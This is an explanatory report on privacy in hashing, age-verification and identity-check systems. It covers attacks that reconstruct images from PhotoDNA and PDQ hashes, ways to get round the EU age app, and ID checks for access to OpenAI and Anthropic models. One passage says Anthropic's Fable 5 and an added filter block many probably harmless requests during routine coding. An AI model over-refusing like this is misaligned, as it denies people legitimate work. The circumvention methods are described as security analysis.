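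Hawkes and colleagues extended this in 2024 to four kinds of hash, including PhotoDNA and PDQ. They trained their models on only 1,000 photographs of celebrities, using a graphics card released in 2015. Many of the reconstructions, though inexact, showed the person's hair colour and length, face shape and some of the background. The team concluded that services should treat these hashes almost as carefully as the pictures themselves.

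Their measurements support this less well for PDQ, which Take It Down uses, than for PhotoDNA. To score a reconstruction, they hashed it again and counted how many bits matched the hash of the original. With PDQ as the scoring hash, reconstructions from PDQ hashes matched the originals on 54.8% of bits on average. Two unrelated hashes match on about half their bits by chance, so by this measure the average PDQ reconstruction was barely closer to the original than an unrelated picture would be. Hawkes and colleagues instead treat a score of around 50% as half of the picture's features recovered. Reconstructions from PhotoDNA scored higher, at 61.3%, and reached 87% when the team scored them with a simpler hash.

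Madden and colleagues were even more sceptical. They had some success reconstructing faces and handwritten digits, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and the faces were not good enough to identify anyone. Their attempts failed with a more varied collection of pictures. They argue that a model trained on similar pictures learns what such pictures usually look like and fills in the rest, so a plausible face may come more from the training photographs than from the hash. PhotoDNA hashes probably reveal more than PDQ hashes because they are 1,152 bits long, over four times the length.

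New work on PhotoDNA makes it hard to attribute everything to the training photographs. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (2026), Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, of Ghent University and KU Leuven in Belgium, worked out a mathematical description of an algorithm whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. They used this description to recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash. Their attacks, which can also evade detection and create false matches, take seconds or minutes on a laptop. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft confirmed at least some of them work on the version now in use.

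NCMEC's assurance to young people that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values" is too strong, even though rough shapes are far from a recognisable person. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 about their results and received no reply. NCMEC was still giving users this assurance in July 2026.

For most victims the added exposure is still small. Someone who stole the list would have millions of hashes without names, and could recover at best blurred pictures of strangers. In the 2017 trial, by contrast, an insider could have seen a sharp picture attached to a Facebook account. But reconstruction methods may improve, and platforms that hold a hash today may still hold it when they do. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) produced high-resolution images from hashes computed by neural networks, although PDQ and PhotoDNA do not use neural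 networks.

Hawkes and colleagues therefore suggest that people submit a picture only if it is already online, or if they have serious reason to think someone will soon post it on a participating platform. This seems sensible, because when a former partner is threatening to post a picture, the benefit of using the service far outweighs the risk of a leaked hash. Hashing every intimate picture as a precaution carries the same risk for each one, with much less chance of benefit.

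Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of the hash's bits at random as a simple defence. In their tests on faces, flipping 10% made the reconstructions from PhotoDNA much worse, but flipping bits also makes matching harder. At that rate, with a 256-bit hash, even an exact copy of the picture would differ in about 26 places. A platform that allowed 31 differences would have almost no room left for edits, and raising the limit would produce more false matches.

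### Comparing hashes in secret

A platform doesn't need to see the hash of a picture that nobody has posted there. Hawkes and colleagues propose to hide such hashes with private set intersection, which would reveal only the matches. A simple version works as follows:

1. The user's device scrambles the hash of the reported picture with a secret key and sends the result to the platform, which cannot unscramble it.
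2. The platform scrambles this result again with a secret key of its own.
3. The platform also scrambles the hashes of all the pictures it stores and sends them to the user's device.
4. The device scrambles each of these again with its own key and returns them in the same order.
5. The platform looks for doubly scrambled hashes that are equal. The order of the two scramblings makes no difference, so identical hashes end up identical, and the platform learns which of its pictures the user reported.

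If a reported hash matches nothing on the platform, the platform learns only that someone reported a picture it does not have. If the hash does match, the platform already has the picture and learns nothing new about what it shows. A dishonest platform could test the hash against pictures it doesn't store, but it cannot list every possible intimate picture the way it could list common passwords.

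The resources required depend mostly on who performs the user's part. A scrambled hash typically takes up about 32 bytes, so a platform with a billion pictures would have to send each user 32 gigabytes and receive as much back. For the 130,000 submissions that Take It Down received in 2025, that would be about 4 million gigabytes in each direction. Hawkes and colleagues therefore suggest that NCMEC do most of the work for users, using a protocol designed to compare a small list with a very large one. They knew of no existing protocol that did both and planned to build one, so the resources it would need are not yet known.

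A rough calculation suggests that the amount of data need not be a serious obstacle. If NCMEC could use one key for all users, a platform would have to send NCMEC each new picture's scrambled hash only once. For 360 million uploads a day, that is less than 12 gigabytes in each direction, which is very little for a company of Facebook's size. But NCMEC would have to handle this traffic for every participating platform, quickly enough to avoid delaying uploads. Platforms can currently check uploads against a list on their own computers. Under this scheme they would depend on a nonprofit's servers for every picture, and smaller platforms might decide not to join.

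Edited pictures are a bigger difficulty. The simple protocol finds only identical hashes, so if resizing a picture changes 12 bits of its hash, the two scrambled results look unrelated. Platforms would need a protocol that measures distances between hidden hashes, which takes much more computation. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) does this with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, so even a thief who copies the database cannot read the hashes. Apple instead designed a perceptual hash that usually stays exactly the same after small edits.

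### Who controls the list

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find child sexual abuse images among the photos people uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compute each photo's hash with the NeuralHash algorithm, and a form of private set intersection would compare the hash with an encrypted list from NCMEC and other child safety organisations. Apple would learn nothing about photos that did not match, and could decrypt matching photos only once the number in an account passed a threshold. Apple's staff would then review those photos and might report the user to the authorities.

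The cryptography limited what Apple could learn about its users, but it also hid the list of hashes from them. There are good reasons to hide such a list, since hashes of abuse images could reveal something about the victims and help offenders avoid detection. But users could not check that the list covered only abuse images, so critics feared that governments would get other images added. If the hash of a protest poster were added, for example, the protocol would look for the poster on people's phones just as it looked for abuse images.

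Apple's reviewers might have noticed the poster, but they would offer little protection if the government was pressuring Apple itself. Researchers have since designed ways for the public to verify some facts about a hidden list. The algorithm also needs checking, because other research that Hawkes and colleagues cite showed that a hashing algorithm could secretly recognise particular faces as well. In 2023 Apple said it could not carry out its plan without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

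Research has also cast doubt on Apple's claims about accuracy. Apple had put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. If NeuralHash's 96-bit codes were spread evenly, someone would have to hash about 280 trillion pictures to expect one accidental match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several among about 65,000 portraits of faces, and Apple reproduced all of their results. These matches do not directly disprove Apple's figure, because a single false match would not have passed the threshold for flagging an account, but someone with many similar portraits could get several.

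StopNCII's list raises less of this concern because platforms compare its hashes with posted pictures that they can already see. A government that wanted Facebook to search for a protest poster could demand this without using StopNCII's list. Apple's plan, by contrast, would have created a new way to search photos on people's own devices. The danger would grow if governments required similar scanning in encrypted messaging apps. Britain's Online Safety Act includes a power to require this, although the government has conceded that such scanning is not yet technically feasible.

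StopNCII also has no central authority deciding what belongs on its list. Anyone can add a hash, and each platform judges the matching picture. If StopNCII adopted private set intersection, platforms would still see the pictures that matched, so they could still reject false reports. The public would have to trust each platform to judge reports honestly, but it already has to trust platforms to moderate everything else.

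### Pictures nobody has hashed

None of these improvements helps to find a new deepfake, because a hash can find only copies of a picture that someone has already hashed. Every AI-generated image is technically new (Fortune, 2026). If an abuser makes a fake from someone's holiday photograph, the fake's hash is on no list, and the victim may not know that it exists. StopNCII accepts deepfakes, but only once the victim has a copy. It can then help to stop that fake from spreading, but the abuser can generate another in seconds.

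The problem is growing, at least among children. Report Remove, a service of the Internet Watch Foundation and Childline, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed someone had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the rise may come from greater awareness of the service, and some of the images may not have been made with AI.

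A face registry like YouTube's can find a new fake because it searches for a person's face instead of a particular picture. But someone who wanted protection from both real and fake pictures would have to give platforms a scan of their face as well as a hash of each picture they feared someone might post.

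## Age checks: the Discord breach and proofs that reveal only age

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers might have obtained photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Discord only needed to know whether each user was old enough, but the photos revealed much more. The European Union is now testing an app that uses anonymous credentials to prove only that a user is old enough.

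### What the attackers took

Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) attributes the incident to a breach at 5CA, a contractor that helped with its customer support. According to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*, 5CA denied that its systems were hacked, and said that it had never handled government IDs for Discord and that human error may have caused the incident. The attackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had used a support agent's login to spend 58 hours inside Discord's account at Zendesk, whose software stores support requests. Zendesk also denied that its systems were compromised.

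A stolen login would explain most of this, but not why 5CA says it never handled IDs when Discord says its contractor used them to review appeals. Someone with a login could read Discord's support requests without breaking into either company's systems.

The number of photos is also in dispute. The attackers claimed to have 2,185,151, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Greig's *Discord says 70,000 users had government IDs exposed in third-party breach* quotes Discord's reply that such numbers were wrong and "part of an attempt to extort a payment". Cyber Daily's *Discord updates breach disclosure, government IDs of tens of thousands compromised* (2025) reports that the attackers were unsure how many IDs they held, but counted about 521,000 support requests about age verification. If that count is right, the attackers' claim implies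 about four photos per request, while Discord's figure of 70,000 users implies that only about one request in seven exposed an ID. Either is possible. The attackers wanted a ransom and had reason to exaggerate, and Discord had at first mentioned only "a small number" of images.

### Why the appeals held the documents

Discord's main age check seems to have left much less to steal. When Discord began testing the check in Britain and Australia in 2025, it said that face scans stayed on the user's device and that it did not keep uploaded IDs afterward. But people whose age the check got wrong had to ask a person to review the result, and the reviewer needed evidence, so they attached photos of their IDs to support requests.

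Support software normally keeps old conversations and their attachments so that the next agent can see what happened. This helps with a billing complaint, but it also means that passports pile up in a system that many agents, including contractors, can open. Discord had some warning of this danger, since it disclosed in May 2023 that someone had broken into an outside support agent's queue of requests, as SecurityWeek notes.

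The breach therefore affected people whom Discord had judged too young, many of them presumably by mistake. Discord says it has stopped working with the contractor, but a new contractor storing the same documents would pose much the same risk. Deleting each photo as soon as an agent had decided the appeal would have reduced the risk far more. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord faced new criticism in February 2026 involving Persona, which also checks IDs for AI companies (covered in the section on identity checks for access to AI models).

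### Documents, faces and signed credentials

Every age check that makes mistakes needs a way to appeal, and the more often it wrongly refuses people, the more of them will have to send documents. Its error rate therefore affects privacy as well as convenience.

Uploading an identity document discloses the most. The website or its contractor sees everything on the document, and usually a selfie to compare with the photo. The document gives an exact date of birth, so a 19-year-old with a valid passport should pass as easily as a 60-year-old. The check lets through minors who use a forged document, or who borrow a real one and fool the selfie comparison. It wrongly refuses adults who have no document, and some whose photo no longer looks like them.

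Estimating age from a face discloses a picture but no name, and if the software runs on the person's phone, even the picture can stay there. But no software can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old by their face, so sites often require a person to look several years older than the legal age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software under a rule called Challenge 25, which admits only people who appear to be at least 25. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's report on these tests, counts a false positive when the software estimates that someone aged 14 to 17 is at least 25.

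By this measure the best software has improved quickly. Biometric Update reported that false positive rates on one set of photos ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% in NIST's first results, published in May 2024. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to its article *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. At that rate, about 17 of every 1,000 minors who tried would get through on their first attempt.

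This strictness burdens young adults. Under Challenge 25, software that correctly judges a 20-year-old to be 20 will turn them away. Such thresholds are common. AgeVerif's *Compliance and Policies Framework*, from a company that sells age checks, sets the threshold for selfies at 25 in Britain, Germany and the United States, and at 23 in France. Most people aged 18 to 22 will therefore fail a selfie check in all four countries and have to prove their age another way.

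Some people well over the age limit also fail the check. In the May 2026 results, one program from Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded. Biometric Update does not give the ages behind these figures, and the rate would be much lower for pensioners than for people in their late twenties. If the rates held for 10 million adults, half of them women, about 940,000 would be wrongly refused. If each then sent in a passport, their appeals would collect over 13 times as many people's IDs as Discord admitted losing. Errors also vary with ancestry. Two developers had only just reduced relatively large errors for East African women, and one had also done so for East African men.

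Age checks probably work less well in practice than in these tests. NIST (2026) mainly uses photos from visa applications, immigration interviews, border crossings and police stations, where an official was usually present. A child at home can try again in different light or hold up a picture of a parent, and software that guesses ages well may still not catch this.

Anonymous credentials, the third method, require people to show a document only to the body that signs the credential. They are practically impossible to forge, but any errors in the first check remain. They also add a new source of error, because the person holding the phone may not be the person who passed that check.

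### How a phone proves "over 18"

The EU age verification app is the most ambitious public attempt to use such credentials. The European Commission publishes a design and working code, which member states adapt into national apps. The steps below follow the Commission's *How It Works* and its more detailed *Threat Model*, published in August 2026.

1. The person proves their age to an issuer, an approved body that signs credentials. They can log in with a national electronic ID, scan a passport and take a selfie, visit a counter at a post office, or use a banking app that has already identified them.
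2. The issuer checks that the age app is genuine and sends it a batch of 30 signed statements. Each one says that the holder is over 18 and gives no name or birth date. It is tied to a secret key on the phone and expires within three months.
3. The phone stores the statements. If it has secure hardware, it keeps the keys there, where other software cannot easily copy them.
4. A website that wants proof of age sends the app a fresh random number. The app shows which website is asking, and the person approves with a PIN or a fingerprint.
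5. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that the phone holds an unexpired statement from an approved issuer, and that the matching key has just signed the website's random number. The statement itself never leaves the phone.
6. The website checks the proof using a list of approved issuers that it downloaded earlier, so it does not need to contact the issuer.

The random number prevents anyone from recording a proof and using it again, since the next website will send a different number. Checking a signature takes a long calculation, and in the fifth step the phone has to show the website that the calculation came out right without revealing the numbers that went into it. The phone does the calculation and commits to a scrambled record of every step, mixed with random values that hide the real ones. It then has to answer tests on random combinations of those steps. If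 even one step were false, almost every combination would fail to add up, and the phone cannot choose which combinations are tested, so in practice it can pass only with a genuine signature.

The issuer learns who the person is and that they wanted a proof of age, but not where they use it. The website learns from the proof only that the person is over 18. It may know more from other sources, including the person's real name if they have logged in with it.

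Zero-knowledge proofs keep the signature hidden from websites, so they can't use it to link a visitor's records. A simpler design would send the website the signed statement itself, which contains no name either, but every signature is unique. If a phone showed the same statement to a pornography site and a gambling site, the two could compare records and see that they had the same visitor. If the issuer had kept a copy, it could tell them who the visitor was.

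Some phones cannot yet produce these proofs, so the EU system allows them to send plain statements instead. iPhones were among them in April 2026, according to Biometric Update. The phone uses each plain statement only once, which stops websites from linking visits. But an issuer that secretly kept copies could identify a visitor if the website sent it the statement. The Commission accepts this risk because identifying a visitor this way would require deliberate wrongdoing by a regulated body and the website's cooperation. That reasoning would be less reassuring if a government ordered the issuer and the website to cooperate.

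The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) had objected to an earlier version of the design in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, because that version only recommended zero-knowledge proofs. The Commission made the proofs mandatory in August 2026, except on phones that need the fallback.

### The EU app in late 2026

The Commission declared the app "technically ready" on April 15, 2026, and two weeks later European Commission (2026) guidance urged member states to make it available by the end of the year. Testing continued in November, when the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* listed seven countries running pilots (France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland) and had just added instructions for testing against the Danish and French versions.

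The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would extend age checks across social media, app stores, games and AI services, according to Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026). The EU also plans to ban children under 13 from social media and to enforce the ban with its age-verification app, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). Sites can't identify children under 13 without checking other users too, so the ban could require most of Europe's social media users to undergo an age check.

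Paul Moore, a security consultant, found the first serious flaw within days of the April announcement. According to TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, the app was storing sensitive data, including photos and biometrics, unencrypted on the phone. The Commission said it had fixed this in a new version on April 17. This was embarrassing for an app sold on privacy, but a thief would have needed to get into phones one at a time, whereas Discord's attackers apparently needed only one login to reach tens of thousands of IDs.

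TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) reports that Moore later built two browser extensions that passed the age check. One imitated the app but left out the ID check. The other forwarded a website's request to a phone elsewhere, which returned a genuine proof. He said that neither attack undermined users' privacy, and that both would still work whatever protections the Commission added. The Commission said it also relied on parents, and that the aim was to avoid "the unintended exposure of kids to inappropriate content", when asked what it was doing about circumvention.

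The August revision protects better against imitation apps than against forwarding. Issuers must now check that an app is genuine before sending it any statements, so an imitation should have nothing valid to show. To prevent forwarding, the standard method uses Bluetooth to confirm that the phone is near the computer asking for proof. But the app has an older method for browsers that do not support the standard one, and the European Commission claims only that the Bluetooth check defeats remote sharing when sites use the standard method. Moore's second attack may therefore still work on sites that accept the older method.

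The privacy protections make this sort of abuse harder to notice. If one phone supplied zero-knowledge proofs for 10,000 teenagers, websites could not tell that the proofs came from the same phone, because they are designed to prevent websites from linking them. The Commission relies partly on each statement being single-use, but its description of how the app deletes used statements covers only those presented without zero-knowledge proofs.

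### What the first check still exposes

Tech Policy Press points out that people must still share proof of identity and biometric data at least once. Since the credentials last only three months, they may have to do so about four times a year. The short lifespan limits the damage from a stolen phone or signing key, but an issuer could mishandle a passport at each renewal.

An early demonstration app avoided even this disclosure by comparing the passport photo with the selfie on the phone and sending neither to a server. But the issuer then has to trust a result from a phone that belongs to the person with a motive to cheat. The Commission's *Threat Model* accepts this criticism. It tells countries not to release the phone-only version, and either to add a server that helps check the document and the face or to use a national electronic ID. Making the check harder to cheat thus means disclosing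 more to the issuer.

The Commission says issuers should discard document images immediately, but the design cannot force them to. Discord's case suggests that the process for handling failed automatic checks needs the most scrutiny. If a national app tells people whose selfie did not match to email a photo of their passport to a help desk, a similar collection of documents will build up again. The post office counter is a much better appeal route because the clerk can look at the passport and hand it back.

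Adults can also lend their credentials. A parent or older sibling can approve a request for a child sitting next to them, or set up the app on the child's phone and leave it with 30 proofs. Setting it up with a passport requires the adult's face, but some electronic ID systems need only codes, which the adult can send from anywhere. The Commission considered requiring the enrolled person's face for each use but rejected this as a disproportionate invasion of privacy. If issuers enforce the limits on how many batches one person can obtain, this should at least prevent a large trade in borrowed proofs.

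Bart Preneel, one of the cryptographers behind the PhotoDNA attacks, told TechRadar that the objections are "much more fundamental than a bug in an app". Teenagers can use a virtual private network to appear to be in a country without age checks, or move to obscure sites with fewer rules. Refugees and migrants without papers lose access to services they are old enough to use. Preneel also fears that governments could end up unmasking their critics. The current proofs would not let them, but Moore predicts that when anonymous checks fail to keep children out, politicians will ask for people's identities instead. The cryptography does not prevent such a demand, but meeting it would require a visible change to the app or the law, which opponents could fight.

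### Proving that someone is human

As AI systems get better at posing as people, websites may also want to know whether a user is human. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way for users to prove this. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, which they could use on any website without giving their name. A spammer with 10,000 AI-run accounts would then need 10,000 willing people.

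The proposal, unlike an age credential, must let the website recognise a returning person. For this, the phone can combine a secret in the credential with the website's name to compute a pseudonym, and prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. A person always gets the same pseudonym on one website, so a ban still applies when they return. They get an unrelated pseudonym on another website, and neither the two websites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms. If age checks used this method, a site could detect one phone being used to pass checks for 10,000 teenagers, but it would also recognise each adult on every return visit.

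The one-per-person rule makes enrolment more intrusive. An age issuer can delete a person's data as soon as it has signed their credential, but a personhood issuer must keep enough to refuse them a second one. A government could use its existing register of citizens, while an issuer without one needs something else that stays the same about each person, usually biometrics.

World ID, the largest project of this kind, uses irises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. A person looks into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their face and eyes and computes an iris code, a biometric template of the iris pattern. The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled, and if it finds no match, the person receives a World ID. Irises differ much more from person to person than faces, which would produce too many false matches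 in a large registry. Anyone with a false match would still be turned away, though, and could not easily prove that they had never enrolled.

Several regulators have objected, mostly to the enrolment rather than the proofs. Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 after complaints that World, then called Worldcoin, gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw consent. The company accused the authority of bypassing EU procedure, since Bavaria's regulator was already leading an investigation, but it soon added age checks and a way to delete iris codes. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the company to stop scanning there, finding that it did not need to collect face images and had no good reason to keep images for up to ten years to train its AI. In January 2025 Brazil barred it from paying people for scans,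 because the money could influence their consent.

The company has reduced what it holds. It says the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the person's phone and then deletes them. In 2024 it also began splitting each iris code into pieces that reveal nothing on their own and giving them to separate organisations. Their computers can compare a new code with the old ones without reassembling the pieces. A thief would have to break into more than one organisation to read any code, but the organisations could still agree to use the codes for something else, such as checking whether a particular person had enrolled.

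Tools for Humanity argues that the split codes are anonymous, so European privacy law should no longer apply to them. Bavaria's regulator ordered the company in December 2024 to provide a deletion procedure that meets European standards, and the company appealed. No single organisation can read the codes, which supports the company's argument, but the system must still recognise the same eye again to work, which supports the regulator's. Once someone's codes are deleted, that person can also enrol again and get a second World ID, a problem that age credentials do not have.

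## Identity checks for access to AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, now ask some users for a government ID and a selfie. A website that checks ages doesn't need to keep a record of visitors after letting them in, but an AI company may later want to ban a user or find out who they were. The anonymous proofs that suit age checks can't do all of this, but other designs could do most of it without revealing the user's name to the company.

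### Who has to show an ID

OpenAI began identity checks in April 2025 with developers who build products on its models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation could unlock advanced models once someone verified it with a government ID. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now lists business records as well as government IDs, and limits each person to verifying one account or organisation. Developers who fail the check keep the access they already had.

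Many people can use a model through an app after only one person has shown ID. If a developer's app has 100,000 customers, OpenAI may have seen one passport, and the developer may know the customers only by their email addresses. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not individual users. At the time, Microsoft and Google offered business customers tools to manage access themselves.

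A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them, so OpenAI's models refuse many requests to find such flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* that security researchers who pass an identity check would get fewer refusals. OpenAI later added tiers for people who could give more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

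By November 2026 OpenAI called the scheme Daybreak and had divided it into two levels. Daybreak Blue relaxes refusals on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the more capable Astra. Daybreak Red relaxes them on Astra too, and gives approved organisations a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Organisations need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber, and must send their requests from an approved network address.

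Anthropic divides access more sharply, releasing one underlying model in two forms in June 2026, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. In September, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

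In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some ordinary Claude users for an ID and a live selfie. Its privacy policy has covered these checks since July 8, but only for consumer accounts, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic told reporters the checks would affect a "small subset" of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. But in *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic also mentions routine checks and "certain capabilities" that it doesn't name, so it could ask many more people.

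In an appeal, a passport can show that someone is an adult, or that Anthropic hasn't banned them before under another account. It is still an odd thing to ask for, because it doesn't show whether they broke the rules.

### The order to exclude foreigners

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to the models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

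The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. It also warned that such an order could cover people who use a model through another company's software and may never deal with the AI company directly.

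Techzine suggested that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy so it could bring the models back. Anthropic denied a connection, and the dates support its denial. The company had been asking some users for ID since April, and PPC Land dates the new policy to June 8, four days before the order. The existing checks would not have solved the problem either, because Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which American states also issue to foreign residents.

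### What the companies gain

Without an identity check, a banned user can open a new account with a new email address in minutes. If every account requires an ID that no other account has used, the user has to borrow, buy or forge one to return.

Identity checks also slow down distillation, which means copying a model by training another model on its answers. Suppose this takes 10 million answers and each account can request 1,000 a day. One account would need 27 years, but 1,000 accounts would finish in ten days. If each person could have only one account, the copier would need documents from 1,000 people. Outside observers have guessed at companies' motives for these checks. Techzine thought distillation by Chinese competitors might be one of Anthropic's, and the research firm Forrester listed theft of intellectual property among OpenAI's likely concerns in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification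 For Access To Its Latest Models*.

Forrester also expected OpenAI to use the checks to keep out developers from barred countries. The country that issued a person's passport is harder to disguise than their location, which a virtual private network can hide. The test is still rough, because it may shut out an emigrant whose only documents come from a barred country, and it admits a citizen of a supported country who is working for someone in a barred one.

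Vetted access is the strongest reason for an ID check, because the person who shows ID gets something in return. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code can look the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. If the company doesn't know who is asking, it has to help both or refuse both. Anthropic set Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, and a filter it added after the June order blocks still more of them during routine coding. A security researcher may gladly show a passport to avoid these blocks.

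A passport doesn't show that its owner has permission to test a particular company's servers. OpenAI tells Daybreak members to work only on systems they own or have authorisation to test, and it presumably has to take their word for much of this. The ID check probably works mainly as a deterrent, since people who have given their legal name have more to lose if they lie.

Verified accounts also become more valuable to thieves. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy. A thief who learns the password can't get in without the device. A dishonest member could still sell the account and mail the key to the buyer, but couldn't easily sell the same account to many buyers at once.

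It is hard to tell how much misuse the checks prevent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states on its verification page how many banned users the checks catch. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expected fewer attacks and some deterrence, but this was a forecast. A good test would compare serious violations among similar accounts with and without a check. It would also need to track where excluded users went, because less misuse of Claude does little for the public if attackers move to another model.

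### Where the documents go

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, a San Francisco company, to check identity documents. Under Anthropic's policy, the data collected can include an image of the ID showing the person's ID number and date of birth, a photo or video of their face, and a biometric template computed from that photo or video. Persona holds the ID and selfie images. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them to its own systems, but it can view them through Persona's platform, for instance when reviewing an appeal.

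This is safer than the arrangement behind the Discord breach because Anthropic's staff can view the original in Persona's system without making a second copy that someone has to remember to delete. But an attacker who stole the login of an employee with access might still be able to view the documents.

OpenAI may have similar access. In *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user points out that Persona's technical documentation describes how its clients can retrieve a person's government ID. This suggests that OpenAI could retrieve the IDs, but not that it does.

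Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a retention period on its verification page. Anthropic says only that it sets the rules for how long Persona keeps the data. OpenAI does promise to immediately delete IDs that people submit to prove their age. The rule of one account per person may explain why it doesn't promise the same for identity checks. OpenAI or Persona must keep something from the first check, such as the ID number or a face template, to notice that someone is verifying a second account.

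Anthropic promises not to train its models on identity data, and to share it only with its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires further sharing. The May 2026 version of *Identity verification on Claude* also allowed Persona to use the data to improve its own fraud prevention. This slightly changed the data's purpose, since a passport submitted to use Claude could help Persona improve a product it sells to others. The current wording lets partners use the data only to provide and support "verification and fraud prevention", which is narrower but still somewhat vague.

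Anthropic partly relies on users' consent to process their biometric data. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that the policy doesn't explain what happens to people who refuse, although consent counts under European law only if they can refuse without being penalized. If a user with a flagged account must submit a face scan or lose the account, it is hard to call their consent free.

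### The Persona files

In February 2026 security researchers reported finding nearly 2,500 Persona files, totalling 53 megabytes, on a server that anyone could open. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, confirmed the files were genuine but said they were a readable version of code that Persona already sends to every user's device in compressed form. He didn't think it was good to have them online, but did not consider it a major vulnerability. Gioino does not report any users' documents among the files.

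The code showed that Persona offers 269 kinds of check. Some compare faces with watchlists or look for "politically exposed persons", a banking term for officials and others whose position makes them a corruption risk. Others search for bad press in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage. Song did not dispute this list, but said clients choose from it, and that a social media platform checking ages would not need the same checks as an employer investigating a job applicant.

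In a passage that The Blaze quotes, the researchers told people who had uploaded a selfie for access to a chatbot that the image was "now being compared against a database of every politician". The code shows that Persona's software can make this comparison, but not that OpenAI had turned it on for every user.

According to longform.social's summary of the researchers' report, the code lets Persona keep lists of faces for up to three years, while OpenAI promised "up to a year" in its privacy policy. This evidence is also inconclusive, because both could be true if three years is the most Persona allows any client and OpenAI chose less.

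The researchers also suspected links with the US government. They connected the server with FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and said some files mentioned codenames from active intelligence programmes. Song denied any ties to the government, to the immigration agency ICE or to Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for American security agencies. He also denied that Persona links people's faces to financial records or police databases. He said Persona was seeking FedRAMP approval so it could verify employees, although The Blaze quotes a Persona announcement that it was already authorised to serve federal agencies.

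Persona could therefore have written some of this code to sell identity checks to agencies, which would explain much of what the researchers found. That would not mean that any agency receives chatbot users' selfies. But users can't confirm Song's denials, because code on their devices doesn't show what Persona does with their data on its servers.

### What users risk

OpenAI says in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) that people bring AI "deeply personal questions". Subscribers who pay by card have usually given their name already, so a check mainly adds an ID number, a date of birth and an image of their face. People who use a free account with an invented email address lose much more privacy, because the check attaches their legal name to conversations that were previously hard to trace.

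Persona holds the passports and Anthropic holds the conversations, so a thief who broke into only one company would not get both. This separation does not protect users from Anthropic, which can connect the two, or from a court that orders it to. PPC Land notes that in February 2026 the US Justice Department argued that attorney-client privilege does not cover conversations with Claude.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around its safeguards, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained. When the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic committed, among other things, to report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A report on a verified account could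 include the user's name and ID number. That would be useful if the user were planning an attack, but much less welcome to someone whose harmless work had triggered a filter.

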